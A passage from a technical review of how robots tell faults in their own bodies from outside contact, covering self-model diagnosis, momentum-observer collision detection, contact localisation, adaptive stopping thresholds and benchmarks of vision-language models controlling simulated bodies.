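The self-model predicted positions better, but reaching was slightly more accurate with the manufacturer's description on the targets that both could attempt. There were too few targets, over too small a range of movement, to show which is better for control. Feedback from the marker reduced the self-model's median miss from 6.2 to 4.3 millimetres over its 14 targets.

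Using a simulated arm, Chen and Tan found that picture quality was a poor guide to how accurately a self-model located the hand. They compared two self-models that were identical except for their joint axes. One model's axes came from marker-style measurements of the hand's position, and the other's came from fitting images. The models' scores on a standard measure of picture quality differed by 0.55 decibels, or roughly 13% in squared pixel error. But the model with axes from images was wrong about the hand's position by 34.2 millimetres on average, compared with 2.5 for the other. When Chen and Tan changed the background from white to black, the less accurate model got the better picture score.

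One reason is that a smooth cylinder is symmetric, so pictures barely show whether it has turned about its own axis. A robot can't detect the problem by checking its own calculations either. When used to reach a target, both models found joint angles that they predicted would put the hand within about 0.03 millimetres of it. When the simulated arm carried out the commands, it missed by 2.3 millimetres with one model and 7.6 with the other.

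This limits what we can conclude about earlier methods from a low image error. Hu and colleagues measured accuracy only on 2D images, which they list as a limitation. The robot's ability to follow a spiral is some evidence that their model's kinematics was usable, but an independent measurement of the hand's position would be better evidence.

### Has the body changed, the world, or a sensor?

Hu and colleagues also replaced one of their robot arm's links with a bent one. The network's predicted pictures no longer matched the real ones, but the match improved after it trained on new pictures. They tried training sets of 10 to 10,000 new pictures. But retraining can improve the match whatever caused the mismatch. If someone had knocked the camera instead, the arm would also have appeared in the wrong place, and the network could have learned a deformed body that fit the new pictures. A shift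 in the background would have shown that the camera had moved, but the software removes the background before training.

During data collection, Hu and colleagues' software treated a joint's failure to reach its target within a second as a sign that the arm had hit something. This rule is reasonable for a healthy arm, but a jammed motor would produce the same reading, and the robot would then mistake a fault in its own body for contact with an outside object, an own-as-outside error.

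Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues also tried to identify what had changed. When the observed shape no longer matches the prediction, their software searches for the joint angles that best fit the camera data and compares them with the commanded angles. In one test, they unplugged a motor so that its joint stayed at 90 degrees. The inferred angle was about 90 degrees whatever the command, which pointed to a broken motor. In another test, they attached a plastic stick to the end of the arm. The inferred angles matched the commands, so the software attributed the mismatch to a change in the body's shape.

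The diagnosis works because the software has to choose between only two explanations, a failed motor or a changed shape. Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues don't say what to do when both happen at once. An object leaning against the arm could also be mistaken for an added part, since the cameras show only that the shape differs from the expected one.

#### A bent forearm or a load on the hand

The arm with 3 unexplained newton-metres at its elbow shows how a further movement can help. Suppose its forearm weighs 80 newtons, with its centre of gravity 0.3 metres from the elbow, and the robot holds it still at 60 degrees above the horizontal. The elbow should then carry 80 × 0.3 × cos 60° = 12 newton-metres, but the sensor measures 15. Two possible explanations are:

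bent forearm: 24 × cos(angle − 8.7°)

load on the hand: 24 × cos(angle) + 6 × cos(angle)

The forearm may have bent near the elbow, so that its centre of gravity hangs 8.7 degrees lower than the joint sensor indicates. A bag weighing 10 newtons may be hanging from the hand, 0.6 metres from the elbow. Or the torque sensor may be faulty, either adding 3 newton-metres to every reading or increasing every reading by 25%. All four explanations fit the first measurement exactly. The table shows what the torque sensor should read under each explanation, in newton-metres, if the robot then moves its forearm.

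| Forearm position | Nothing wrong | Bent forearm | Load on the hand | Sensor 3 too high | Sensor 25% too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60° above horizontal | 12 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Horizontal | 24 | 23.7 | 30 | 27 | 30 |
| Straight up | 0 | 3.6 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Lowering the forearm to the horizontal distinguishes the bend from the load. The bend would make the reading slightly lower than expected, while the load would make it 6 newton-metres higher. Bongard and colleagues' rule would choose this movement over raising the forearm, because the two predictions differ by 6.3 newton-metres when the forearm is lowered and by only 3.6 when it is raised.

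If a bag on the robot's hand raises every torque reading at the elbow by 25%, the robot cannot distinguish the bag from an elbow sensor that reads 25% too high, whatever position the forearm is in. It needs a second sensor, such as one at the shoulder, where the bag also changes the torque but a faulty elbow sensor does not.

#### Comparing independent sensors

*How Uncertain Is My Action?* (2026) describes an experiment that used a camera as the second sensor. A robot arm's base joint was 10 degrees off, but its joint sensors showed nothing unusual. The camera on its wrist indicated a rotation of 10.1 degrees. When the software corrected for this, the median reaching error fell from 36–38 millimetres to 3.0–5.5, about as low as the arm's normal variation between repeated movements. The researchers created the fault in software, and the method needs recordings of the healthy arm from the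 same session as a reference. Two sensors also aren't enough to determine which one is wrong when they disagree. To tell a joint fault from a camera that had slipped on its mount, the robot would have needed a third source of information, such as a camera fixed to the table.

Failed tasks are also ambiguous, because a robot can move exactly as intended and still not achieve anything. *Know Your Body* (2026), on robots controlled by vision-language models, therefore separates three questions: whether the requested movement took place, whether the body responded as the self-model predicted, and whether the movement had the intended effect. If a robot's hand reaches a door handle but the door stays shut, only the third answer is no, and the robot has no reason to revise its self-model. If something blocks the view, the robot records the outcome as unknown rather than as a failure.

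### Tools as temporary body parts

A held tool changes the body without damaging it. A robot with a broom has to treat the handle as part of itself when it plans a path through a doorway, and stop doing so when it puts the broom down. Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues tested this kind of change, as well as damage, by attaching the plastic stick to their robot arm. Updating the self-model to include the stick took 50 new examples and about eight minutes of training.

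Eight minutes of retraining is acceptable for a permanent attachment but too slow for a robot that changes tools often. Retraining also overwrites the model of the bare arm, which the robot will need again later. In *Know Your Body*, the robot instead stores how it is holding an object separately from its model of its body. If the object slips, the robot updates only the record of its grip. It proposes a new body model only when reliable measurements keep disagreeing with the old one.

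Monkeys seem to make a similar temporary change. Hoffmann and colleagues describe neurons that respond both to touch on the hand and to the sight of objects near it. After a monkey had used a rake to reach for food, these neurons also responded to objects seen along the length of the rake. They did not do so when the monkey merely held the rake, so use seems to matter more than contact. It would be risky for a robot to make this change only after using a tool, because a long tool can hit someone as soon as the robot picks it up.

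If the tool is heavy, the robot has to include its weight in the dynamics model as well as adding its shape, or the extra load may look like outside contact.

### Relearning within a minute

The fastest recent methods prepare for damage in advance. In *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials*, Avtges, Ketchum and colleagues (2026) worked with a soft robot wrist that senses force by how much it deforms. Six flexible plastic lattice cylinders support the wrist. When a strut breaks, the cylinder becomes softer, and the same deformation corresponds to a different force.

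Before using the wrist, Avtges and colleagues cut and burned dozens of cylinders and trained a network to predict the force for different kinds of damage. They then chose 30 representative damage states. When new damage occurs, the network itself stays the same, and the software only looks for the mixture of the 30 predictions that best fits a short recording:

predicted force = a₁ × prediction for state 1 + … + a₃₀ × prediction for state 30

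Finding the weights a₁ to a₃₀ is a simple calculation. For a single cylinder, the whole process took 37 seconds, including 30 seconds of recording, and reduced the squared error by 87% on average. In a test of the complete wrist, a robot arm slid the wrist along a curved surface, guided only by the forces the wrist sensed. The undamaged wrist stayed in contact for 85% of the path. After Avtges and colleagues burned one cylinder and cut another, the wrist lost contact early and never reached the end. Once it had adapted, it again stayed in contact for 85% of the path, averaged over three trials.

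A robot using this method should recalibrate after a repair, just as it does after damage, because a repair can also change the body's stiffness. Cylinders that the team cut and glued back together were about 9% stiffer or softer than before.

The short recording has to include a known force, either measured by a separate force sensor or applied by an object of known weight. Because the outside force is already known, the robot can attribute the remaining mismatch to its body, which avoids the problem of the bent forearm and the bag. If the assumed weight were wrong, however, the software would treat the difference as damage.

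Other methods look for a new way of moving without first working out what has changed. Avtges and colleagues note that this can work very well for a clearly defined task such as walking, but it doesn't produce a self-model that the robot could use for sensing. Some tests also leave out diagnosis. *Nine Trials to Recover* (2026) disables 20% of the actuators in simulated soft robots, tells the software which ones have failed, and measures how quickly the robots regain their performance. The paper warns that trying out movements after damage is not necessarily safe. Diagnostic movements carry the same risk, since lowering a bent arm to the horizontal could break it or bring it down on the person who was leaning on it.

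### Mistaking a passing push for damage

A robot that adapts quickly can also adapt to something that is about to go away. Suppose the elbow's software adds a correction to its predicted torque and updates it once a second:

new correction = old correction + rate × (unexplained torque − old correction)

A person now leans on the forearm for 20 seconds, adding 3 newton-metres. How much of this the robot absorbs into its self-model depends on the rate:

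| Rate per second | Correction after the person has leaned for 20 seconds | Time to learn 90% of a real, lasting change |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.6 newton-metres | 22 seconds |
| 1% | 0.5 newton-metres | 3 minutes 49 seconds |

At the faster rate, the robot has attributed most of the person's weight to its own body, which is an outside-as-own error. When the person steps away, the motors briefly push up with 2.6 newton-metres too much, and the arm may jump. If a second person leaned on it in the same way at that moment, the residual would be only 0.4 newton-metres, and the robot might not detect the contact. The slower rate largely avoids this error, but after real damage the robot's self-model stays wrong for almost four minutes.

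One possible compromise is to adapt at both speeds. *ε-WM* (2026) updates a learned model of a robot's dynamics on a fast and a slow timescale, and was tested on two robot arms whose payload increased and stayed higher. In *CERNet* (2025), a robot changes only its temporary internal state when something unexpected happens. Researchers briefly pushed the robot while it was drawing a letter. Its prediction error rose sharply and its later predictions shifted, but after the push ended, the arm gradually returned to its original path. The experiment does not show how much harm permanently retraining the robot on such a push would do.

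How long a change lasts does not show whether it is in the robot's body or in the world, because an undamaged robot may carry a bag for an hour or walk on sand all day. *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (2026) acknowledges that its fault detector may raise false alarms when a healthy robot moves onto new terrain. It suggests keeping one reference for harmless changes in the surroundings and another for faults in the robot. To choose which reference to update, the robot would still need a second sensor or a well-chosen movement. In case it chooses wrongly, it can keep its old self-model, repeat the original movement later, and switch back if the old model again predicts the result better.

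## Telling self-touch and self-made forces from outside contact

A robot can use a model of its own shape to interpret touch. When its right hand touches its left forearm, both register contact, but when a person touches the forearm, only the forearm does. Robots with electronic skin can use this difference directly. Most robots have no such skin and must infer contact from the torque at their joints, where the torque from their own weight and movement is often larger than that from the push they need to detect.

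### Two touches at once

Hoffmann (2017) points out in *The role of self-touch experience in the formation of the self* that this double touch happens only in certain postures. Some neurons in the monkey brain fire when the animal touches part of a limb to another part of its body, but only if the skin registers the contact and the joints are in the right position.

A robot can apply a similar test by checking whether two patches of skin registered a touch at almost the same moment, then using its joint angles to calculate whether the patches are in the same place. If a person grips both of the robot's wrists, the touches may happen at the same time, but the wrists are too far apart to be touching each other.

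Self-touch also lets a robot check its body model without a camera. The contact happens at one point in space, but the robot can calculate the position of that point twice, once through each arm:

mismatch = contact position through the left arm − contact position through the right arm

In 2014, Alessandro Roncone, Hoffmann and colleagues used this idea to calibrate the iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot with skin on its arms. The robot touches one arm with a finger of the other hand in many postures, and software adjusts the body model to minimize the mismatches.

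One touch is not enough to identify a fault, because different faults can produce the same mismatch. If the elbow sensor is off by 2 degrees, a patch of skin 0.2 metres beyond the elbow is 7 millimetres from where the robot expects it. A finger 7 millimetres shorter than in the model causes an equally large mismatch. If the robot then touches a patch only 0.1 metres from the elbow, the sensor fault causes a mismatch of 3.5 millimetres, but the short finger still causes one of 7. A patch of skin glued on in the wrong place causes a mismatch only when the robot touches that patch.

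Self-touch cannot reveal some errors, however often the robot repeats it. If every length in the model is 5% too long, the two calculated positions still agree, so the robot needs at least one length from another source. The iCub had learned a map of its skin by 2017, but Hoffmann notes that its self-touch movements still came from modules that engineers designed.

The double-touch test fails when skin covers only part of the body. If a bare metal finger touches a covered forearm, only the forearm registers the contact, and the robot may mistake its own touch for outside contact. A held spoon touching the arm can cause the same error, because the palm was already registering the spoon before it reached the arm. Soft skin can also press against itself where a joint bends, which Fu, Li and colleagues (2025) mention in *UniTac* as a source of errors.

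Mistaking outside contact for self-touch is the more dangerous error. If a person's hand gets caught between the robot's palm and its forearm, both patches of skin register a touch at once, only a few centimetres apart. A robot that allows for large errors in its body model could classify this as self-touch. Good calibration therefore improves safety as well as accuracy, because the robot can require the calculated positions of the two touches to be closer together before it treats them as self-touch.

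### Estimating a push from momentum

A robot without skin can look for contact in the residual. It could predict the torque at each joint, but this requires the arm's acceleration, which it usually has to calculate from successive speed readings. Small errors in speed then become large errors in acceleration. De Luca and Mattone (2005), in *Sensorless robot collision detection and hybrid force/motion control*, avoided this problem by using the momentum residual they had developed to detect motor faults.

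For a single joint, momentum is inertia multiplied by speed. In free movement, only the motor, the arm's weight and friction change it. A momentum observer uses this fact in three steps:

1. The robot multiplies the arm's inertia by the joint's measured speed to get the measured momentum.
2. It predicts the momentum by adding up the effects of all the torques it knows about, including its current estimate of the outside torque.
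3. It multiplies the difference between the two by a fixed number, the gain, to get a new estimate of the outside torque.

With r for the estimated outside torque and K for the gain, the calculation is:

measured momentum = inertia × joint speed

predicted momentum = starting momentum + running total of (motor torque − weight torque − friction torque + r) × time step

r = K × (measured momentum − predicted momentum)

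When someone pushes the arm, the measured momentum moves away from the predicted momentum and r grows. Once r equals the push, the prediction accounts for it and r stops growing:

rate of change of r = K × (outside torque − r)

The estimate therefore follows the outside torque with a short lag, which also smooths out some of the sensor noise. An arm with several joints needs one estimate for each joint, plus an extra term because moving one joint changes the inertia at the others. According to De Luca's lecture slides at Sapienza University of Rome, the method works for any movement and any controller, as long as the robot's motor torques, joint positions, joint speeds and equations of motion are known.

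The pattern of residuals across joints also helps locate a contact. A push on the forearm can load the elbow and shoulder but not the wrist, so the joint farthest from the base with a clear residual usually shows which link was hit. In De Luca and Mattone's simulation of a two-link arm, the robot could then slide along the obstacle with a controlled force.

#### How fast the alarm goes off

Suppose the gain is 50 per second, the alarm threshold is 5 newton-metres, and a contact suddenly adds 10 newton-metres. After t seconds, the estimate is:

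r = 10 × (1 − e^(−50t))

It reaches 5 newton-metres when t = ln 2 ÷ 50, or after about 14 milliseconds. Stronger contacts trigger the alarm sooner:

| Sudden outside torque | Time to alarm, gain of 50 | Time to alarm, gain of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 newton-metres | Never | Never |
| 6 newton-metres | 36 ms | 9 ms |
| 10 newton-metres | 14 ms | 3.5 ms |
| 20 newton-metres | 6 ms | 1.4 ms |

The robot can also miss a strong but brief knock. If the 10 newton-metres last for only 10 milliseconds, the estimate peaks at 3.9 and the alarm does not go off. A gain of 200 would catch the knock, but it would also let more noise through.

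Gravina, Nunziante and De Luca (2024) describe a simpler residual based on the arm's total energy. It is a single number that stays at zero when the arm moves without contact. But a push changes the arm's energy only if the arm is moving, so this residual can't detect a person leaning on a stationary arm.

#### A tool that looks like a push

Suppose the robot picks up a 1-kilogram tool that is missing from its model and holds it out horizontally, 0.5 metres from the joint. The tool's weight adds a torque of 1 × 9.81 × 0.5 = 4.9 newton-metres, just below the alarm threshold of 5. The observer's output is the same as for a steady downward push from outside, although the torque comes from the robot's own tool.

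The alarm is now far too sensitive to downward pushes and not sensitive enough to upward ones. Without the tool, a 10-newton push at the hand, up or down, would reach the threshold. With the tool, a downward push of 0.2 newtons is enough, while an upward push has to exceed 19.8 newtons. Accelerating the joint upward at 1 radian per second squared adds another 0.25 newton-metres, which sets off the alarm without any contact.

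Raising the threshold to 10 newton-metres would prevent these false alarms, but the robot would then miss upward pushes of almost 30 newtons. Adding the tool to the model prevents them without making the robot less sensitive to pushes, provided the tool's weight is known and the robot detects when it puts the tool down.

### Learning what free movement feels like

Even an arm carrying no load may be hard to model. Shao, Singh and colleagues (2025) note in *Collision Detection for Low-Cost Robot Manipulators Using Probabilistic Residual Torque Modeling* that the momentum observer depends on accurate equations of motion, and that working these out precisely requires torque sensors that are expensive for a cheap arm.

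*FACTR 2* (2026) describes NEXT, a method that replaces the equations with a neural network. The arm moves for ten minutes without touching anything, and the network then trains for about one minute to predict motor torque from the recent joint angles, joint speeds and gaps between commanded and actual positions. Subtracting this prediction from the torque calculated from the motor's current gives the residual.

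The team tested NEXT on a Franka arm with built-in torque sensors. The table gives the average error per joint in newton-metres.

| Method | Free movement | Contact with a person |
|---|---|---|
| NEXT | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Observer based on equations | 2.43 | 1.47 |
| Franka's own sensors | 0.45 | Used as the reference |

NEXT matched the built-in sensors well, though the contact column measures agreement with Franka's estimate rather than with a separately measured force. A threshold has to lie above nearly all of the peaks in the error, so 0.5 newton-metres may be too low even though the average error is 0.4.

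The network learns to treat whatever the arm carries during those ten minutes as part of the body. If the arm held the 1-kilogram tool during training, the tool's weight would not appear in the residual. When the robot later put the tool down, the missing weight would look like an upward push of 4.9 newton-metres.

#### When the prediction follows the contact

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CoPRE*, identify another weakness. When an arm bumps into something, it slows down and falls behind its command. A network that receives the arm's latest readings may have learned that an arm in this state needs more torque, so it also predicts some of the torque the contact is causing. This shrinks the residual, and the robot mistakes an outside force for its own effort (an outside-as-own error).

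Their method withholds the last three joint readings (60 to 100 milliseconds) from the network but still supplies the commands for that period. For the most recent moments, the prediction therefore depends on the motor commands rather than the arm's response, which makes it closer to a true efference copy. The method also gives less weight to joints whose residuals vary a lot in free movement, and it raises the alarm after three high scores in a row.

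Zhu and colleagues had two robot arms push stacks of books that took between 1.5 and 5.5 newtons to start sliding. Each arm made 45 pushes.

| Method | Contacts detected, ARX L5 arm | Contacts detected, right arm of Unitree G1 |
|---|---|---|
| CoPRE | 74.1% | 82.2% |
| Network based on NEXT | 0% | 16.3% |
| Equations of motion | 0% | 42.2% |

The two zeros are partly due to strict calibration. On the ARX, each method had to use a threshold that gave no false alarms in a set of recordings that included movements quite unlike the pushing task. When Zhu and colleagues calibrated only on the pushing movement, the NEXT-based network detected 22% of contacts with the lightest stack and all contacts with the heaviest. The equations for the ARX also left out joint friction, which put them at a disadvantage.

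With everything else unchanged, detection on the ARX fell from 74.1% with the recent readings withheld to 3.7% when the network received them. On the G1, it fell from 82.2% to 64.4%.

CoPRE is better suited to light contacts than to fast reactions. On the G1, it detected only 20.7% of contacts within a tenth of a second of the expected moment of contact, and 82.2% within half a second. If contact continues, the affected readings eventually enter the earlier history that the network uses, so the residual may gradually shrink even while a person is still leaning on the arm.

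The same kind of subtraction works for soft robots, using shape instead of torque. In *Self-Sensing for Proprioception and Contact Detection in Soft Robots*, Jing, Anderson and colleagues (2024) used the temperature and electrical resistance of a silicone limb's artificial muscle to predict how the limb should bend. If a separate measurement shows a different bend, something is pressing on the limb. They combined the temperature, resistance and measured bend to estimate the contact force, with an average error of 0.025 newtons.

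### What a lower threshold costs

Zhu and colleagues also measured how detection changes with the rate of false alarms that the calibration allows, given here as the share of contact-free time the robot spends in alarm.

| Arm | False alarms allowed in calibration | Contacts detected | False alarms in new, varied movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARX | 0% | 74.1% | 3.3% |
| ARX | 1% | 95.6% | 12.4% |
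| G1 | 0.1% | 58.5% | 0.14% |
| G1 | 1% | 82.2% | 0.86% |

On the ARX, a slightly lower threshold catches most of the contacts the robot would otherwise miss, but it causes false alarms during an eighth of the robot's free movement. Even the strictest threshold, which gave no false alarms in calibration, produced some in new movements. A builder therefore can't rely on the false-alarm rate from calibration alone, especially if the robot will later make movements or carry loads that the recordings did not include. Zhu and colleagues did not test changes in payload.

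The right balance depends on the job. An arm sliding a book onto a shelf can pause and try again, but a robot that traps someone's fingers needs to react at once. The same arm may face both situations in one day, which is a reason to vary the threshold with the task.

### Finding the point of contact

A torque reading alone is not enough to locate a push. A force of 10 newtons acting 0.4 metres from a joint produces the same torque as 20 newtons at 0.2 metres. Readings from several joints narrow down the possibilities, but different contacts can still produce identical readings.

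Han and Kim (2026), in *Mixture of Flow Matching and Particle Filter for Proprioception-Based Online Contact Estimation*, handle this by keeping many guesses at once. They used a seven-joint arm with torque sensors in its joints and a force sensor under its base. The software repeats four steps:

1. A momentum observer estimates the outside torque at each joint. The software also subtracts the arm's own weight and movement from the base sensor's reading.
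2. The software spreads guesses about the contact point over the arm's surface, close to its previous guesses.
3. A neural network trained on tens of millions of simulated contacts suggests further points from the current readings alone. This helps the software when the contact is far from all its earlier guesses.
4. The software keeps the guesses that best explain the readings or best fit the previous step, and uses the force that goes with them.

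In 200 trials on the real arm, the highest-rated guess was off by an average of 1.6 centimetres for one contact and 2.9 for two. The force was off by 2.6 and 6.8 newtons. Han and Kim's abstract gives smaller position errors, 0.36 and 0.88 centimetres, but these are the distances from the true contact to the nearest of all the guesses. A robot couldn't know which guess was nearest, so the larger errors better indicate how accurately it could locate a contact.

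The software can track at most two contacts, and it may merge two neighbouring pushes into one. In simulation, it missed a second contact in 0.4% of trials, nearly always when the two contacts were on adjacent links.

UniTac, a system by Fu and colleagues, learns from examples in which a person touches known points on a robot, rather than using equations. For Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, they recorded touches at 104 points in 50 postures, which took two and a half hours. For a Franka arm, they used ten points in 25 postures, which took 12 minutes. The average error in locating a touch was 7.2 centimetres on Spot and 8.0 on the Franka arm, accurate enough to tell a pat on the back from a push on the side.

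The robots stood still during each recorded touch, so the network never had to distinguish touch from the forces of movement. Fu and colleagues measured the error on a fifth of the same recordings, and it may be larger in new postures. They warn that a different gripper could make the results worse, for much the same reason that an unknown tool causes errors in the momentum observer.

Extra force sensors can reduce the ambiguity. In *Collision Detection, Identification, and Localization on the DLR SARA Robot*, Iskandar, Eiberger and colleagues (2021) extended the momentum observer with additional force and torque measurements and could locate several contacts at once. According to Fu and colleagues, a 2024 paper by Iskandar and others used such redundant sensors to give a robot a fine sense of touch without skin. A person can then give the robot commands by touching particular places on its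 arm.

In *Sensorless Localization and Estimation of External Contact Force*, Castelmare and De Luca (2025) instead combined the momentum residual with a set of guesses like Han and Kim's, using a seven-joint arm. Contacts near the hand are easier to estimate than contacts near the base because they can affect more joints, which gives the robot more readings to compare.

### When to stop

After detecting a contact, a robot still has to decide whether to stop. Industrial robots with skin usually stop at any touch. In *Adaptive Electronic Skin Sensitivity for Safe Human-Robot Interaction*, Rustler, Misar and Hoffmann (2024) varied the skin's sensitivity across the robot's body, as pain thresholds vary across the human body. They covered a UR10e industrial arm with 11 pressure-sensitive pads. When every pad was equally sensitive, the task took 10.0 seconds on average. This fell to 7.3 seconds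 with the most elaborate setting, which adjusted each pad's sensitivity 25 times a second according to how fast and how heavy that part of the arm was at that moment.

That design had a safety problem, because a pad with a high threshold could miss a dangerous impact that produced little pressure in the pad. In the later version, Rustler, Misar and Hoffmann (2026), in *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, had the robot register every touch and then estimate how hard the impact was:

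force = speed × √stiffness ÷ √(1 ÷ robot mass + 1 ÷ mass of the body part)

The robot mass in this formula is the effective mass, which is how heavy that part of the robot is to whatever it hits. It depends on the robot's posture and direction of movement. The stiffness is 75,000 newtons per metre, the value for the back of a human hand, and the body part's mass is 5.6 kilograms, the value for an arm.

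Suppose two parts of the robot each hit a hand at 0.6 metres per second. A part with an effective mass of 3 kilograms produces an estimated force of 230 newtons, and one of 15 kilograms produces 332. The safety limit is 280 newtons if the hand can move away, so the robot would continue after the first impact and stop after the second. If the hand is trapped against a table, the limit is 140 newtons and the robot should stop in both cases.

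In ten real runs at this speed, the adaptive rule cut the average task time from 14.5 seconds with a stop at every touch to 8 seconds, and the number of stops from eight to four. After detecting a contact, the arm took 0.22 seconds to come to rest. This is far longer than the 14 milliseconds in the momentum example, so faster detection would not have shortened the total reaction time much.

The evidence for safety is weaker than the evidence for speed. Rustler and colleagues measured 60 impacts against a fixed device, with an average force of 98 newtons, or about 117 newtons (standard deviation 53) after correcting for a layer of foam. Their formula had predicted 175 newtons, so they call the prediction conservative. The average impact was indeed weaker than predicted, but if the forces followed a normal distribution, about one impact in seven would have been harder than predicted, and a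 third would have exceeded the limit of 140 newtons. They acknowledge that the experiments show feasibility but do not fully validate safety.

An unmodelled tool makes the arm heavier than it is in the formula, so the robot may keep moving after an impact that should have stopped it. With the momentum observer, by contrast, the same tool mainly caused false alarms.

### When the robot pushes against itself

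A robot with two arms, or with one arm that can fold back on itself, can set off any of these contact detectors by touching itself. Of the methods here, only the double-touch test on skin directly addresses the difference between self-touch and outside contact.

| Method | What it detects | What happens if the robot touches itself |
|---|---|---|
| Double touch on skin | Two touched patches in the same place | The robot can recognise self-touch if both patches have skin |
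| Momentum observer of De Luca and Mattone | Outside torque at each joint | Looks like outside contact |
| NEXT, from *FACTR 2* | Torque that free movement doesn't explain | Looks like outside contact |
| CoPRE, by Zhu and colleagues | An unexplained force at the hand | Looks like outside contact |
| Han and Kim | Up to two contact points on one arm | May find the contact, but does not label it |
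| UniTac, by Fu and colleagues | One contact point | May find one of the two points, but does not label it |
| Iskandar and colleagues | Several contact points | May find the contacts, but does not label them |
| Rustler and colleagues | The touched pad and the likely force | Treats each pad as if a person had touched it |

On the G1, for instance, CoPRE uses only signals from the right arm, so it could not recognise a push from the left one.

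A robot could recognise such a push by comparing residuals across its whole body. When its right hand presses on its left forearm, the two arms push on each other with equal and opposite forces, which cancel at any joint that carries both arms. For example, if the right hand pushes with 20 newtons, 0.3 metres from the left elbow and 0.5 metres from the axis of the waist, the residual is 6 newton-metres at the elbow and zero at the waist. If another person pushes the same spot equally hard in the same direction, the residual is still 6 newton-metres at the elbow, but 10 at the waist. A robot with a single arm that folds onto itself could make the same comparison using a force sensor under its base, like Han and Kim's.

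But the forces also cancel when a person's hand gets caught between two parts of the robot, because the hand passes the force from one part to the other. A robot that ignored contacts with no effect at the waist would therefore ignore one of the most dangerous kinds. It also has to check the distance between the two parts. If its joint angles show that they are 3 centimetres apart while they push on each other, something is between them.

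Han and Kim's estimates are too coarse for this check, since their average error of 2.9 centimetres is about the thickness of a hand. Joint angles and a well-calibrated body model can give more precise estimates, and the robot can improve that model by touching itself on purpose when nobody is near. If the robot still can't tell whether the gap is empty, it should stop, because an unnecessary pause is far less harmful than closing on someone's fingers.

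## Whether general-purpose AI models know the bodies they control

The contact detectors and self-models described so far mostly rely on a dedicated model of the robot, such as equations for the torque its weight should produce. Many newer robots run on general-purpose AI models without a separate model of the robot. In practice, knowing a body means being able to work out where its parts are and what a command will do to them. A general-purpose model may have learned some of this in training, or it may have to infer it from the robot's sensor data.

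### Two ways to control a robot without a self-model

A network can learn to control a robot from demonstrations. A person steers the robot through a task many times while software records the camera images, the robot's posture and its movements. The network learns to produce the movement that the person would have made next. If the network starts out as a vision-language model (VLM), researchers call the result a vision-language-action model (VLA). Whatever a VLA learns about the robot's body is spread across millions or billions of numerical weights, so an engineer can't simply look up the length of the arm and correct it.

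*How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares some of the ways VLAs receive proprioception. The model π0.5 turns proprioceptive readings into text and adds them to the instruction, while GR00T N1 feeds them straight into the part of the network that produces movements. Nearly all VLAs use only the current reading, which shows where the arm is but not how it got there.

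The other way is to leave a VLM unchanged and connect it to the robot through a harness, which is software that sends the VLM pictures and text, offers it a set of commands and passes the command it selects to a separate controller. The VLM can then select "turn left by 30 degrees" without calculating any joint movements. Many bodies appear in its training data, but its only information about this one comes through the harness.

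### Walking to a sofa and sitting down

Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *HumanCLAW*, a project by Meta and several universities, tested nine VLMs through a harness. Each VLM controlled a simulated human-shaped body in 41 simulated houses. Every half second, the system went through four steps:

1. The VLM receives a picture from the body's viewpoint and a text record of its recent steps.
2. It describes what is in view and chooses a skill, such as walking, turning or sitting, with a distance, angle or height.
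3. For some skills, the harness asks a few questions about the current picture, such as whether the path is clear, and can replace the choice.
4. A separate network turns the skill into a full-body movement, and the simulator works out what the body hits.

Walls block the body and small objects move when it bumps into them, but it can't lose its balance. Failures therefore usually come from a bad choice of skill rather than clumsy execution.

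In each of 1,218 episodes, the VLM had to find an object, walk to within 20 centimetres of it and stop. In 597 of them, the object was a bed, couch or toilet, and the VLM also had to sit on it.

| Model | Found the object | Reached it and stopped | Sat on it | Steps with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1 | 64.9% | 42.4% | 16.8% | 39.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 58.1% | 28.7% | 11.1% | 40.1% |
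| Gemini-2.5 | 58.5% | 21.6% | 3.5% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.1% | 13.9% | 3.4% | 43.4% |
| Claude-4.8 | 32.6% | 8.6% | 1.5% | 44.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 51.0% | 20.9% | 0.2% | 43.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 37.8% | 13.5% | 0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 44.6% | 5.8% | 0% | 34.6% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 46.8% | 0.8% | 0% | 51.2% |

The sitting column covers only the 597 episodes that required sitting, so the best result is about 100 successes. Recognising the object was rarely the problem for the better models. Gemini-3.1 had the object clearly in view in 69.9% of episodes and reported seeing it in 64.9%.

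Li, Gu and colleagues sorted the failures with fixed rules. The table covers all nine models, but only episodes in which the VLM had completed the previous stage.

| Stage | What happened | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Walking to the object (3,706 failures) | Came within 20 centimetres but never stopped | 20% |
| | Kept trying to walk while stuck against an obstacle | 14% |
| | Stopped too far away | 30% |
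| | Other causes, such as losing sight of the object | 36% |
| Sitting on it (513 failures) | Sat down where there was no seat | 58% |
| | Sat on the wrong object or the floor | 14% |
| | Reached the seat but moved off it again | 9% |
| | Never tried to sit | 19% |

They attribute the first two kinds of walking failure (34%) and the first three kinds of sitting failure (81%) to a lack of body awareness. But the rules detect only behaviour, which can have other causes. A VLM that passes close to a sofa and keeps walking may have failed to notice that it had arrived, or may have been trying to line up with the seat. The strict distance limit also explains some of the failures. When the limit is loosened to one metre, Gemini-3.1's success at walking to the object rises from 42.4% to 52.5%, but GPT-5.5's rises only from 13.9% to 15.5%. Sitting down where there is no seat is harder to explain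 unless the model has misjudged where its body is.

The collision figures are also hard to interpret. Legs and feet collided most often, in 28% to 45% of steps, while the head collided in less than 7%. Some of this contact may be unavoidable in a task that requires walking up to furniture. A low figure can mean that the body hardly moved, as with Qwen3.5-27B, which used the fewest steps per episode and never sat on its target.

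### What the models could not feel

The VLMs in HumanCLAW received no joint angles or contact signals. When a leg hit a table, the VLM could detect the collision only from the picture, which might not show the leg. The benchmark therefore doesn't show how these models would use the signals that most real robots have. Li, Gu and colleagues acknowledge that such a signal could be "the missing input rather than a missing faculty".

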